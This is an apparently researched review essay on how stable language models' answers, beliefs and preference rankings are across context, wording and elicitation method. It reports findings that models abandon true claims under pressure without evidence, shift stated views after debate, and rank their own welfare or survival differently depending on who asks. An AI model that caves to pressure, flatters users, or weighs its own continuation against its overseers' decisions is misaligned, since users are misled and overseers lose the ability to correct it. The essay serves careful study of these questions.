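Some of the answers Armstrong inserted were ones no sensible respondent would give, such as calling a tomato a nut. A model could reasonably predict that the same respondent's next answer would be strange too. Letting models give their own first answers would avoid this problem, but the two conversations would then differ by more than one word.

### Refusals and mistakes that repeat

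In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether longer replies have similar effects. They asked similar questions one after another in 20-turn conversations and recorded whether each reply was a refusal, a factual mistake or a case of sycophancy. Across three open models, a refusal was 57 to 59 percentage points more likely after another refusal than after any other reply. For factual mistakes, the gap was only about 12 points.

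However, neighbouring questions were similar by design, so a model might have refused two dangerous requests in a row even if it had forgotten the first. Simhi and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the question the same and varying what the model had done just before it. The gaps in this test were 5 and 17 points on the two sets of requests that models might refuse, and about 3 points for mistakes. These figures come from one model and the earlier, larger ones from three, but they suggest that much of the apparent tendency to repeat earlier behaviour came from the similarity between neighbouring questions.

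The effect on sycophancy was more robust, with gaps of 13 and 20 points when the question stayed the same. Some of the remaining effect on refusals may also be reasonable, because a model has reason to be careful with the next request from a user who has just asked for something dangerous.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that each conversation jumped between topics, the effects mostly disappeared. They think a coherent topic lets earlier behaviour influence later behaviour. But shuffling also separates the dangerous requests from one another, so it would have weakened the pattern even if the models' own replies had never influenced them.

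### What the QQ equality can and can't reveal

Instead of looking inside a model, researchers can look for a pattern in its answers. The QQ equality holds when the share of people who answer two yes/no questions differently, such as those who called Clinton honest but not Gore, is the same in both orders:

*q* = share who answer differently when A comes first − share who answer differently when B comes first = 0

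In the Clinton and Gore poll, the two shares were 22.1% and 22.5%. Kang reports that Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues found a similarly close fit across 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. Probability theory doesn't require the shares to match, because different people answered in each order.

The equality comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum physics, in which measuring one property can affect the measurement of another. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* points out that classical probability predicts no order effect if people already have both answers and the questions merely reveal them. In the simplest quantum version, each question has its own axis, and answering it moves a person's state of mind onto that axis. The chance that the next answer differs depends only on the angle between the two axes, which is the same in either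 order. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* calls the support for the theory "surprisingly strong" because the prediction has no parameters to adjust to fit the data.

But Kang proves that simple repetition satisfies the equality too. Let *a* and *b* be the chances of a Yes to each question when it comes first. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability *r*, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Two answers can then differ only when there is no repetition:

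share who answer differently = (1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

A model that sometimes copies its last answer could pass the QQ test perfectly, because swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change how often its two answers differ. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.7 and the chance of copying, *r*, is 0.3, the answers differ 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time in either order. The order still changes the Yes rates. The second question's rate falls from 70% when it comes first to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64% when it comes second, and the first question's rate rises from 50% to 56% when the order is reversed.

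Repetition is a poor explanation of the human data. It would always pull two ratings together, but the gap between Gingrich's and Dole's ratings grew. It also predicts larger order effects when the two questions' Yes rates differ more. Kang notes that Wang and colleagues found almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.04. This evidence is about people, though, and copying recent text is much more plausible in a language model.

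Failing the test doesn't rule out copying either. In the same example, if people repeat a Yes half the time but a No only 10% of the time, the answers differ 39% of the time in one order and 31% in the other. The equality fails even though copying alone causes the difference.

### A model that was too certain for the test

Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model whose couplings reversed in Armstrong's experiment. Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys. Kang asked the first question, recorded the probabilities of both answers, inserted each answer into a separate conversation, and asked the second question in both. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it gives the probability of every pair of answers.

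With a margin of 2 percentage points, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it. But in 17 of the pairs, the model was more than 99% certain in most of the answers that Kang recorded. When he asked it to play a survey respondent, this was still true of seven of the eight pairs he tried. In a poll, 60% means that some people said Yes and others said No, but most of the model's probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, so a small change in the prompt could move *q* from one extreme to another. For one pair, *q* went from −0.01 to −1.00 when Kang told the model to answer as a respondent.

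A pair of questions can satisfy the equality even when their order greatly affects the answers. In one such pair, the model said Yes to both questions 39% of the time and No to both 61% of the time when one question came first. In the other order, it always said No to both. Its two answers always matched in both orders, so *q* was zero, even though the Yes rate for each question changed by 39 percentage points.

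The verdict also changed for 4 of the 13 pairs that used letters when Kang swapped which answer was labeled A and which was labeled B. In one case, *q* was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 was misleadingly small. Kang concludes that researchers should check whether a model's probabilities are spread out enough before using such a test to explain its answers.

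### Ten rounds of debate and 80,000 words of reading

Longer conversations can contain arguments and facts as well as earlier answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let them debate or read about the topic, and then repeated the question. In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a risky request. In the reading tests, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures.

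The researchers also tested whether the models' actions changed. They gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of positions that changed:

| Model | Stated view, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
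| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Because the models' actions also changed, it is harder to dismiss the changed answers as mere talk. However, similar percentages don't show that a model's views and actions changed on the same questions, and the percentages for Claude after debate weren't similar. In ten-round conversations where one model tried to persuade another, stated views mostly changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

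Changing an answer after a debate is often sensible. A model that first agrees to a dangerous request should refuse it after hearing a good argument for refusing. Geng and colleagues say that Claude often refused such requests and could persuade the other model that they were harmful, so some of GPT-5's shifts may have been improvements. A fair test would also subtract the changes that occur when a model answers the same question twice without a debate in between.

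Comparing methods of persuasion can help show whether the quality of arguments mattered. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its stated views when the other model relied on facts and 64.4% when it cited the opinions of high-status people. If GPT-5 was weighing evidence, the difference would probably be larger, since a celebrity's opinion is usually a weak reason to change one's mind about a moral dilemma. The difference was larger for Claude, which changed 27.2% of its views in response to facts and 15.1% in response to high-status opinions. But nobody checked that the facts were good reasons, so we can't conclude from these figures how much the models should have changed.

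For the reading tests, Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of information from the effect of the mere build-up of text. They blanked out between 10 and 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question, which had no consistent effect. On ten selected questions, Grok 4 still changed between 83% and 90% of its views after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the shifts came from the wider context and not mainly from specific information about the topic.

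That conclusion seems too strong. A text of 80,000 words has thousands of sentences, so removing 200 may leave most of an author's case intact. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds sentences on similar subjects, which may not be the ones that matter to the argument. They also showed Grok 4 only the related sentences, and ten of them were enough to change 77% of its views after conservative material, so length was not essential in that case. Perhaps Grok 4 identified the author's side from a few sentences and answered to match. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare a long text with a short summary of its arguments, and with an equally long text by the same author about something else.

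### Pressure without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of claims that no conversation should overturn: that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Apollo landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user appealed to friendship, argued that a model can't know anything because it only repeats its training data, or used the model's earlier concessions against it, but never offered evidence against the claim itself.

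Every model could be made to give in, either by endorsing the false claim about the Earth's shape or by refusing to take a side. The eight models from October 2025 often did so after an appeal to trust or partnership. Some of the eight from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted such appeals but gave in to arguments about the limits of their knowledge. A typical model first conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then accepted that this was also true of its confidence about the Earth's shape.

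This design separates evidence from pressure better than a debate does, because nothing the user said made a flat Earth more likely. It doesn't separate pressure from the length of the conversation, which would require an equally long conversation without pressure. The sceptical arguments are also real philosophical arguments, so a model that can't answer them has some reason to be less sure of how it knows things. But it would be much more sensible for the model to admit that it has no answer and still believe that 2 + 2 = 4. Sokol and colleagues say that the models tended to hold firm when they had a rebuttal and give in when they didn't.

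The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. A model counted as giving in if it did so in any of five runs, each of which could last 20 turns. If a model gave in on 2% of its replies, and its replies were independent, it would have an 87% chance of giving in at least once in 100 replies. Replies within a conversation are not independent, so this only illustrates how strict the criterion is. Sokol and colleagues also didn't test people, who might go along with a persistent friend without believing them.

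The same may be true of the models. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed to "walk together on this shared ground" and then described what life on a flat Earth would be like. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that a model may have been playing along without saying so.

### What changes inside the model

If a model is only playing along, its internal state might still represent the Earth as round. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in Google's Gemma 3 27B. It looks for a direction in the model's internal states that separates true answers from false ones, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

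Lampinen and colleagues' first attempt to find a direction that separated true from false answers failed when a user declared it "opposite day" and the model had to give wrong answers. The false answers moved to the side that had represented true ones, so the direction had apparently tracked which answer was appropriate in the conversation. The researchers then looked for a direction that worked on both opposite day and ordinary days.

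Even this more robust direction changed during some conversations. In one, the model made increasingly extravagant claims about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, its internal states still separated true from false answers to basic science questions, but the positions of true and false answers were reversed for questions about chakras. When the model answered questions after the conversation, it got 95% of the general ones right, but its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. The positions also reversed for questions about the model's own consciousness after a conversation on that subject, though the correct answers to those questions are more open to dispute.

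The researchers wrote Gemma's side of these conversations using replies from other sources, and got similar results when they had a comparable conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. So an apparent record of a view can affect a model that never reached that view. This supports Armstrong's use of inserted answers, at least for effects of this kind.

Two further tests help to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of accumulated text. In one, the researchers took a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which another model had drafted, and inserted it as Gemma's reply to a user who had asked for a story. Gemma's internal states hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect than the conversation about consciousness, so a lot of text on a topic is not enough to produce the larger effect. In the other test, two copies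 of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the internal states switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A good argument should remain convincing when the other side speaks, so Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its mind.

The researchers' conversations, however, contained little that should have persuaded a careful reader, so they don't show what happens when the arguments are good. To test this, the researchers could have a model read strong new evidence for a surprising but true claim, then ask it to argue the other side. If the evidence caused the internal change, the change should persist while the model argues against the claim.

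## How much of a model's ranking survives a change of context

A person can change many of their answers without changing their overall priorities, and the same might be true of a model. To find out, researchers collect thousands of a model's choices, work out which ranking fits them best, and check whether that ranking holds in other contexts.

### Fitting a scale of value to many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked mainly about the pairs likely to be most informative.

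They then fitted a Thurstonian utility model to each language model's choices. This gives every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The predicted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of one standard deviation gives 84%, and a gap of two gives 98%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predictions match the model's choices as closely as possible. A close fit means that a single scale of value can account for those choices, which would be impossible if the model's preferences were mostly circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

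Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fit the preferences of larger models better, and that the largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. The ranking also partly carried over to open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have developed value systems of their own.

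They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, including a much-discussed finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. For each country they fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* lives:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose saving one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than saving one American life, and *a* is 0.2 for American lives. Then *N* American lives match one Japanese life when 0.2 × ln(*N*) = 0.46, so *N* is about 10. If the two variances add up to 1, a gap of 0.46 means the model picks the Japanese life 68% of the time. If that rate fell to 62%, the gap would be 0.30 and *N* would be about 4.5.

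A small change in a model's choices can therefore more than halve an exchange rate without changing the ranking. With these made-up figures, the model would also choose two American lives over one only 56% of the time. Its large exchange rate would come as much from its weak response to the number of lives as from any favouritism towards Japan.

### When position outweighs preference

Mazeika and colleagues asked models about each pair of options in both orders and pooled the answers. Critics objected that an option's position often influenced the answer more than its content did, so the study might not be measuring preferences. Defenders replied that the utility model already accounts for order effects as part of the variance. Mazeika and colleagues argued that some models express indifference by choosing according to position.

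Treating order as noise is slightly misleading, because a position effect pushes the same way every time. Pooling both orders cancels the push, but it also moves the average towards 50%. Suppose *d* is the log odds that a model would choose *x* over *y* if position had no effect. A bias towards the first option then adds 4 to the log odds when *x* comes first and subtracts 4 when it comes second:

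| *d* | Chooses *x* with no position bias | Chooses *x* when listed first | Chooses *x* when listed second | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 99% | 5% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | more than 99% | 27% | 63% |
| 5 | 99% | more than 99% | 73% | 87% |

The pooled figures still rise with the strength of the preference, so counterbalancing can recover the right ranking if the bias is about the same for every pair. But it distorts the distances between options. An option that would have been chosen 73% of the time now looks almost no better than its alternative. The defenders' claims about rankings are therefore well supported, but the critics have a point about anything that depends on distances, including exchange rates.

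The bias varies with the model and the type of choice, however. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) estimated it separately for 20 models instead of averaging it out. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work assignments by odds of 257 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing between questions to answer, but towards the first when choosing between work assignments. Models that reasoned before answering tended to have much smaller biases.

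If models choose by position because they are indifferent, they should often express indifference when given that option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the comparisons were abstract, every model gave one of these answers at least 48% of the time, and some did so every time. Forced choices therefore seem to hide many pairs that models are indifferent between or don't rank, though a model may also have learned in training that "depends" is a safe answer.

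Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the values using only the comparisons in which a model made a choice when it could decline. For Llama 3.1 405B, this raised the correlation with its forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. A direct test of the indifference defence would check whether the pairs a model declines to decide are those where its forced choice depends on position.

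### The same choice in a news article and a Reddit post

Mazeika and colleagues found that their rankings held up when they changed the language, phrasing or option labels. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task the model was doing when it chose: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They also asked the plain question with no task. For each task, they named it in a line before the question, and in a line after the question they told the model to reason within that task before choosing. Their two experiments collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

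In one experiment, the researchers repeated the utility study with 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, and more computing power for AIs. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each task. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings from any two tasks.

A correlation that high is weaker evidence of a stable ranking when the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because outcomes ranked close together can swap places without changing it much. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The changes were larger for human lives, animals and the AI's own survival than for world events. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions in the school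 essay, two in the video script and none in the other three settings.

The exchange rates between outcomes varied more. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the rate for each pair in every task by dividing one outcome's average utility by the other's, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair, the largest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This ratio was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.69, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68.

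Not all of that is due to the task. Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest exaggerates any random error, so errors of about 10% in each would typically produce a factor of 1.26 even if the task had no effect. A ratio also becomes unstable when one utility is close to zero, which may be why the factor averaged more than 38 for the most extreme 5% of pairs. And because these are ratios of utilities, they can't be read as ratios of lives or dollars. If utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, as in the curve above, doubling a utility is quite different from doubling the amount of money a life is worth.

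The evidence that the task matters more than the wording comes from the other experiment, the country comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, switching between two tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature. This is good evidence about how one model compares countries, but not about how far a paraphrase would move an exchange rate.

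A news article and a Reddit post should often get different answers. A writer naming the country with the better "vibes" will consider the audience, and may pick a less obvious country for casual readers without having changed their own opinion. Compared with its own average, every model leaned towards poorer countries in the video script and towards richer ones when there was no task. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether these shifts reflect a change in preference or a guess about what the user expects.

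That defence is weaker for factual questions. Peru's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether the text is for a newspaper or Reddit, yet the task changed choices significantly in 31% of tests on life expectancy and democracy, compared with 40% on matters of taste. But the factual shifts were mostly small. The average gap between richer and poorer countries changed by 0.4 places on the factual traits and 1.9 on the others.

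Choices about lives are harder to classify. The value of preventing a death doesn't depend on what someone is writing, so by Broome's standard it is the same outcome whatever the task. But a model writing a school essay may take the question to be which side the essay should argue. A researcher could check by asking in some conversations what the essay should say, and in others what the model would choose if the decision were its own. If only the first answer varied with the task, the model would be adapting its writing but not its priorities. In the meantime, the rankings from the plain question can't be treated as the true ones, because they differed from the rest more than those from any other setting except Reddit.

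### When the model's developer asks

A model's ranking can depend on who is asking as well as on the task. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos Preview and described the test in the model's system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model), published in April 2026. The model chose between two situations. In one, Anthropic made a change the model had suggested for its own welfare, such as giving it input into its training. In the other, the model did something mildly helpful, such as saving a user several hours.

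In one version the researchers simply asked which situation the model would prefer. In another they first said they were on Anthropic's model welfare team. A third version added a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the welfare change:

| Model | Plain question | Welfare team named | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
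| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(The card gives both 83% and 91% for Mythos Preview when it names the team. The other models' figures suggest that 91% belongs with the note.)

The three models stayed in the same order in every version, even though every percentage changed. Mythos Preview also seemed very consistent when Anthropic asked it the same question 30 times with different wordings and orders, with only 8% of its answers differing from its majority answer. A model can therefore answer consistently when a question is reworded and still change its answers considerably when the context shows who is asking.

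The model can learn from the team's name who will read its answer and perhaps act on it, but not how much good the change would do. The note about training, by contrast, gives the model a reason to distrust its first answer. Anthropic could test whether the models weighed that reason or just followed a hint by adding the opposite note in other conversations, warning that training may lead models to overvalue their welfare. If a model's answers shifted equally far in either direction, without any evidence for either claim, the model would be following the hint.

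Anthropic also had Mythos Preview choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 everyday tasks, using several phrasings of the question, and ranked the tasks by its choices. Rankings from different phrasings, including questions about which task was most enjoyable or engaging, had correlations of 0.73 to 0.89. When Anthropic asked which task was most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences fell to 0.48. The drop is a good sign, because a model that gave the same ranking for both questions would probably not be reading the questions closely.

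Eleos AI Research, an outside group that also assessed the model for the card, found that the model's reports about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent, but that among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. Newer models are not always more consistent. According to *fable and mythos model welfare*, a commentary on a later card, Mythos 5's answers in welfare interviews were reasonably robust to framing, but less so than Opus 4.8's.

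### Changing only the method of measurement

The studies so far disagree partly because they used different models, outcomes and methods. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the elicitation method. The outcomes were 15 matters that might affect a model, such as shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models faced all of them, five times each, under five methods:

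- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points but can stop when a cost, graded in numbers, gets too high
- the same game with the cost graded in words
- a direct request for the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another
- a prediction of which of two outcomes the model is about to choose

Hung put the scores on a common scale and used generalisability theory, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Three models gave too few usable answers to include, among them Claude, which refused 18% of requests. For the other five, the variation split as follows:

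| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ranking shared by all models under all methods | 0.1883 |
| Differences between models that held under all methods | 0.0279 |
| Effects of the method that all models shared | 0.3124 |
| Differences between models that changed with the method | 0.1963 |
| Variation between repeats | 0.3279 |

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the difference between models' rankings changed with the method (0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279)). Error in the scores would produce some of this change even if the method had no effect, but in simulated data with no such effect, the figure averaged 28% and rarely exceeded 37%.

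The generalisability coefficient measures how well a ranking would hold up if someone repeated the study with new methods of the same general kind. It runs from 0 to 1. With *n* methods and *r* repeats of each, it is:

*G* = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/*n* + 0.3279/(*n* × *r*))

One method used once gives a reliability of 0.051, so only about a twentieth of the measured differences between models would be expected to carry over. Five methods with five repeats give 0.348. Doubling the repeats raises that only to 0.378, while doubling the methods raises it to 0.516. Repeating the same question is therefore a poor way to find out what a model prefers. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 methods.

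These figures leave out the preferences that the models share. If all five would rather do engaging work than be shut down, that preference is part of each model's ranking but isn't counted in the 87.6%. Including shared preferences is a fairer test of whether one model's ranking survives. The share that changes with the method then drops to about 70%, and the coefficient rises to about 0.65 for five methods and 0.21 for a single use of one. The 0.21 is much higher than a twentieth, but still too low to trust a ranking from a single method.

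The methods also fell into two groups that gave different rankings. Forced choices and predictions of those choices gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two games had a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Forced choices had correlations of 0.01 and −0.29 with the games. Hung allows that the negative figure might come from a scoring error in the game with verbal costs, but at least 81% of the differences between models still depended on the method when any one method was removed. Differences between models were largely consistent across methods for human oversight (0.894), but not at all for the deletion of their weights (0.000).

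A change in a model's ranking is harder to justify when only the measurement method changes than when the task changes. Writing for Reddit differs from writing for a newspaper in audience and purpose, and either could matter to the choice. Switching from a forced choice to a points game changes nothing about shutdown, and the researcher is still trying to measure the same preference. The ranking should therefore be the same under both methods (procedure invariance), as it should have been for Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers.

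The model's answers could still be coherent if the methods measure different things. The instructions in the games are to collect as many points as possible, so a model that carries on despite the threat of shutdown may only be following instructions. In that case the game measured obedience and the forced choice measured something else, so the answers don't conflict. But then at most one of those methods measures how the model feels about shutdown.

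### Improved options that models choose less often

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for a more basic kind of inconsistency. Someone who prefers a decent job to a holiday should not switch to the holiday when the job is improved. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, running 20 trials per comparison, with each option listed first in half of them.

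This gave 3,000 curves for each model, showing how often it chose an outcome as the outcome improved. A curve passed if it never went down. On average, 59.5% of curves passed, ranging from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 without chat training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two versions of an outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so they could tell which was better.

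Larger models did not do reliably better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed on 41% of curves and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini on 54%. Reasoning raised those figures to 59% and 74%, though it lowered the score of the chat version of GLM-4.5 from 80% to 71%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that more capable models had fewer preference cycles. The correlation between a model's score on an index of general ability and its rate of cycles was −0.67. The 20 models they tested chose which of two questions to answer and then had to answer it, so the choice had a consequence. The models also agreed on much of the ranking. Most liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products.

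Some of that trend came from position bias. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would in effect be choosing at random, which produces a cycle in 25% of triples. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60. For work assignments it weakened to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is fair as a judgement of the choices, but the cause matters a great deal in deciding whether the model has a stable underlying ranking.

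Even so, both findings can be true, because a model can fail the improvement test without having any cycles. Suppose A+ is an improved version of A, and a model makes these choices:

- A over B 90% of the time
- A+ over B 80% of the time
- A+ over A 99% of the time

The model's usual choices follow the order A+, A, B, so there is no cycle. But improving A made the model choose it less often against B, so the curve goes down and fails. This is a real inconsistency. A Thurstonian model that matched the 90% and the 99% would have to predict at least 90% for A+ against B. Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy measure would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on which option the model favours, and the fitted utilities would get all three pairs right.

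The improvement test is also very strict, because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean only about 8% of steps went down. Ajayi and colleagues found that the closest curve with no dips accounted for about 93% of the variation in an average model's choices, so most curves rose overall even when they failed.

However, a flat curve passes, so a model that always chose the ladder outcome over the alternative, even in its worst version, would get a perfect score. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat, so part of its success may come from responding little to improvements in the outcome.

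The two studies also differed in how far apart their options were. Wang and colleagues' questions came from ten categories, and the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite was typically large enough to predict 97% of choices. Cycles are unlikely between options that far apart. Ajayi and colleagues compared neighbouring versions of a single outcome, where a slight disturbance can reverse the order of two choice rates. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, they likewise found that the broad order held while close neighbours swapped.

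Incomplete preferences could explain some dips without any inconsistency. If a model does not rank A against B, a small improvement to A need not make it choose A. This explanation would predict more failures where values are hard to compare. Models did pass least often on personal freedom (three ladders) and religion (one), and most often on life and species (four), but these categories are small. A better test would give the models a "neither" option and see whether the dips disappear.
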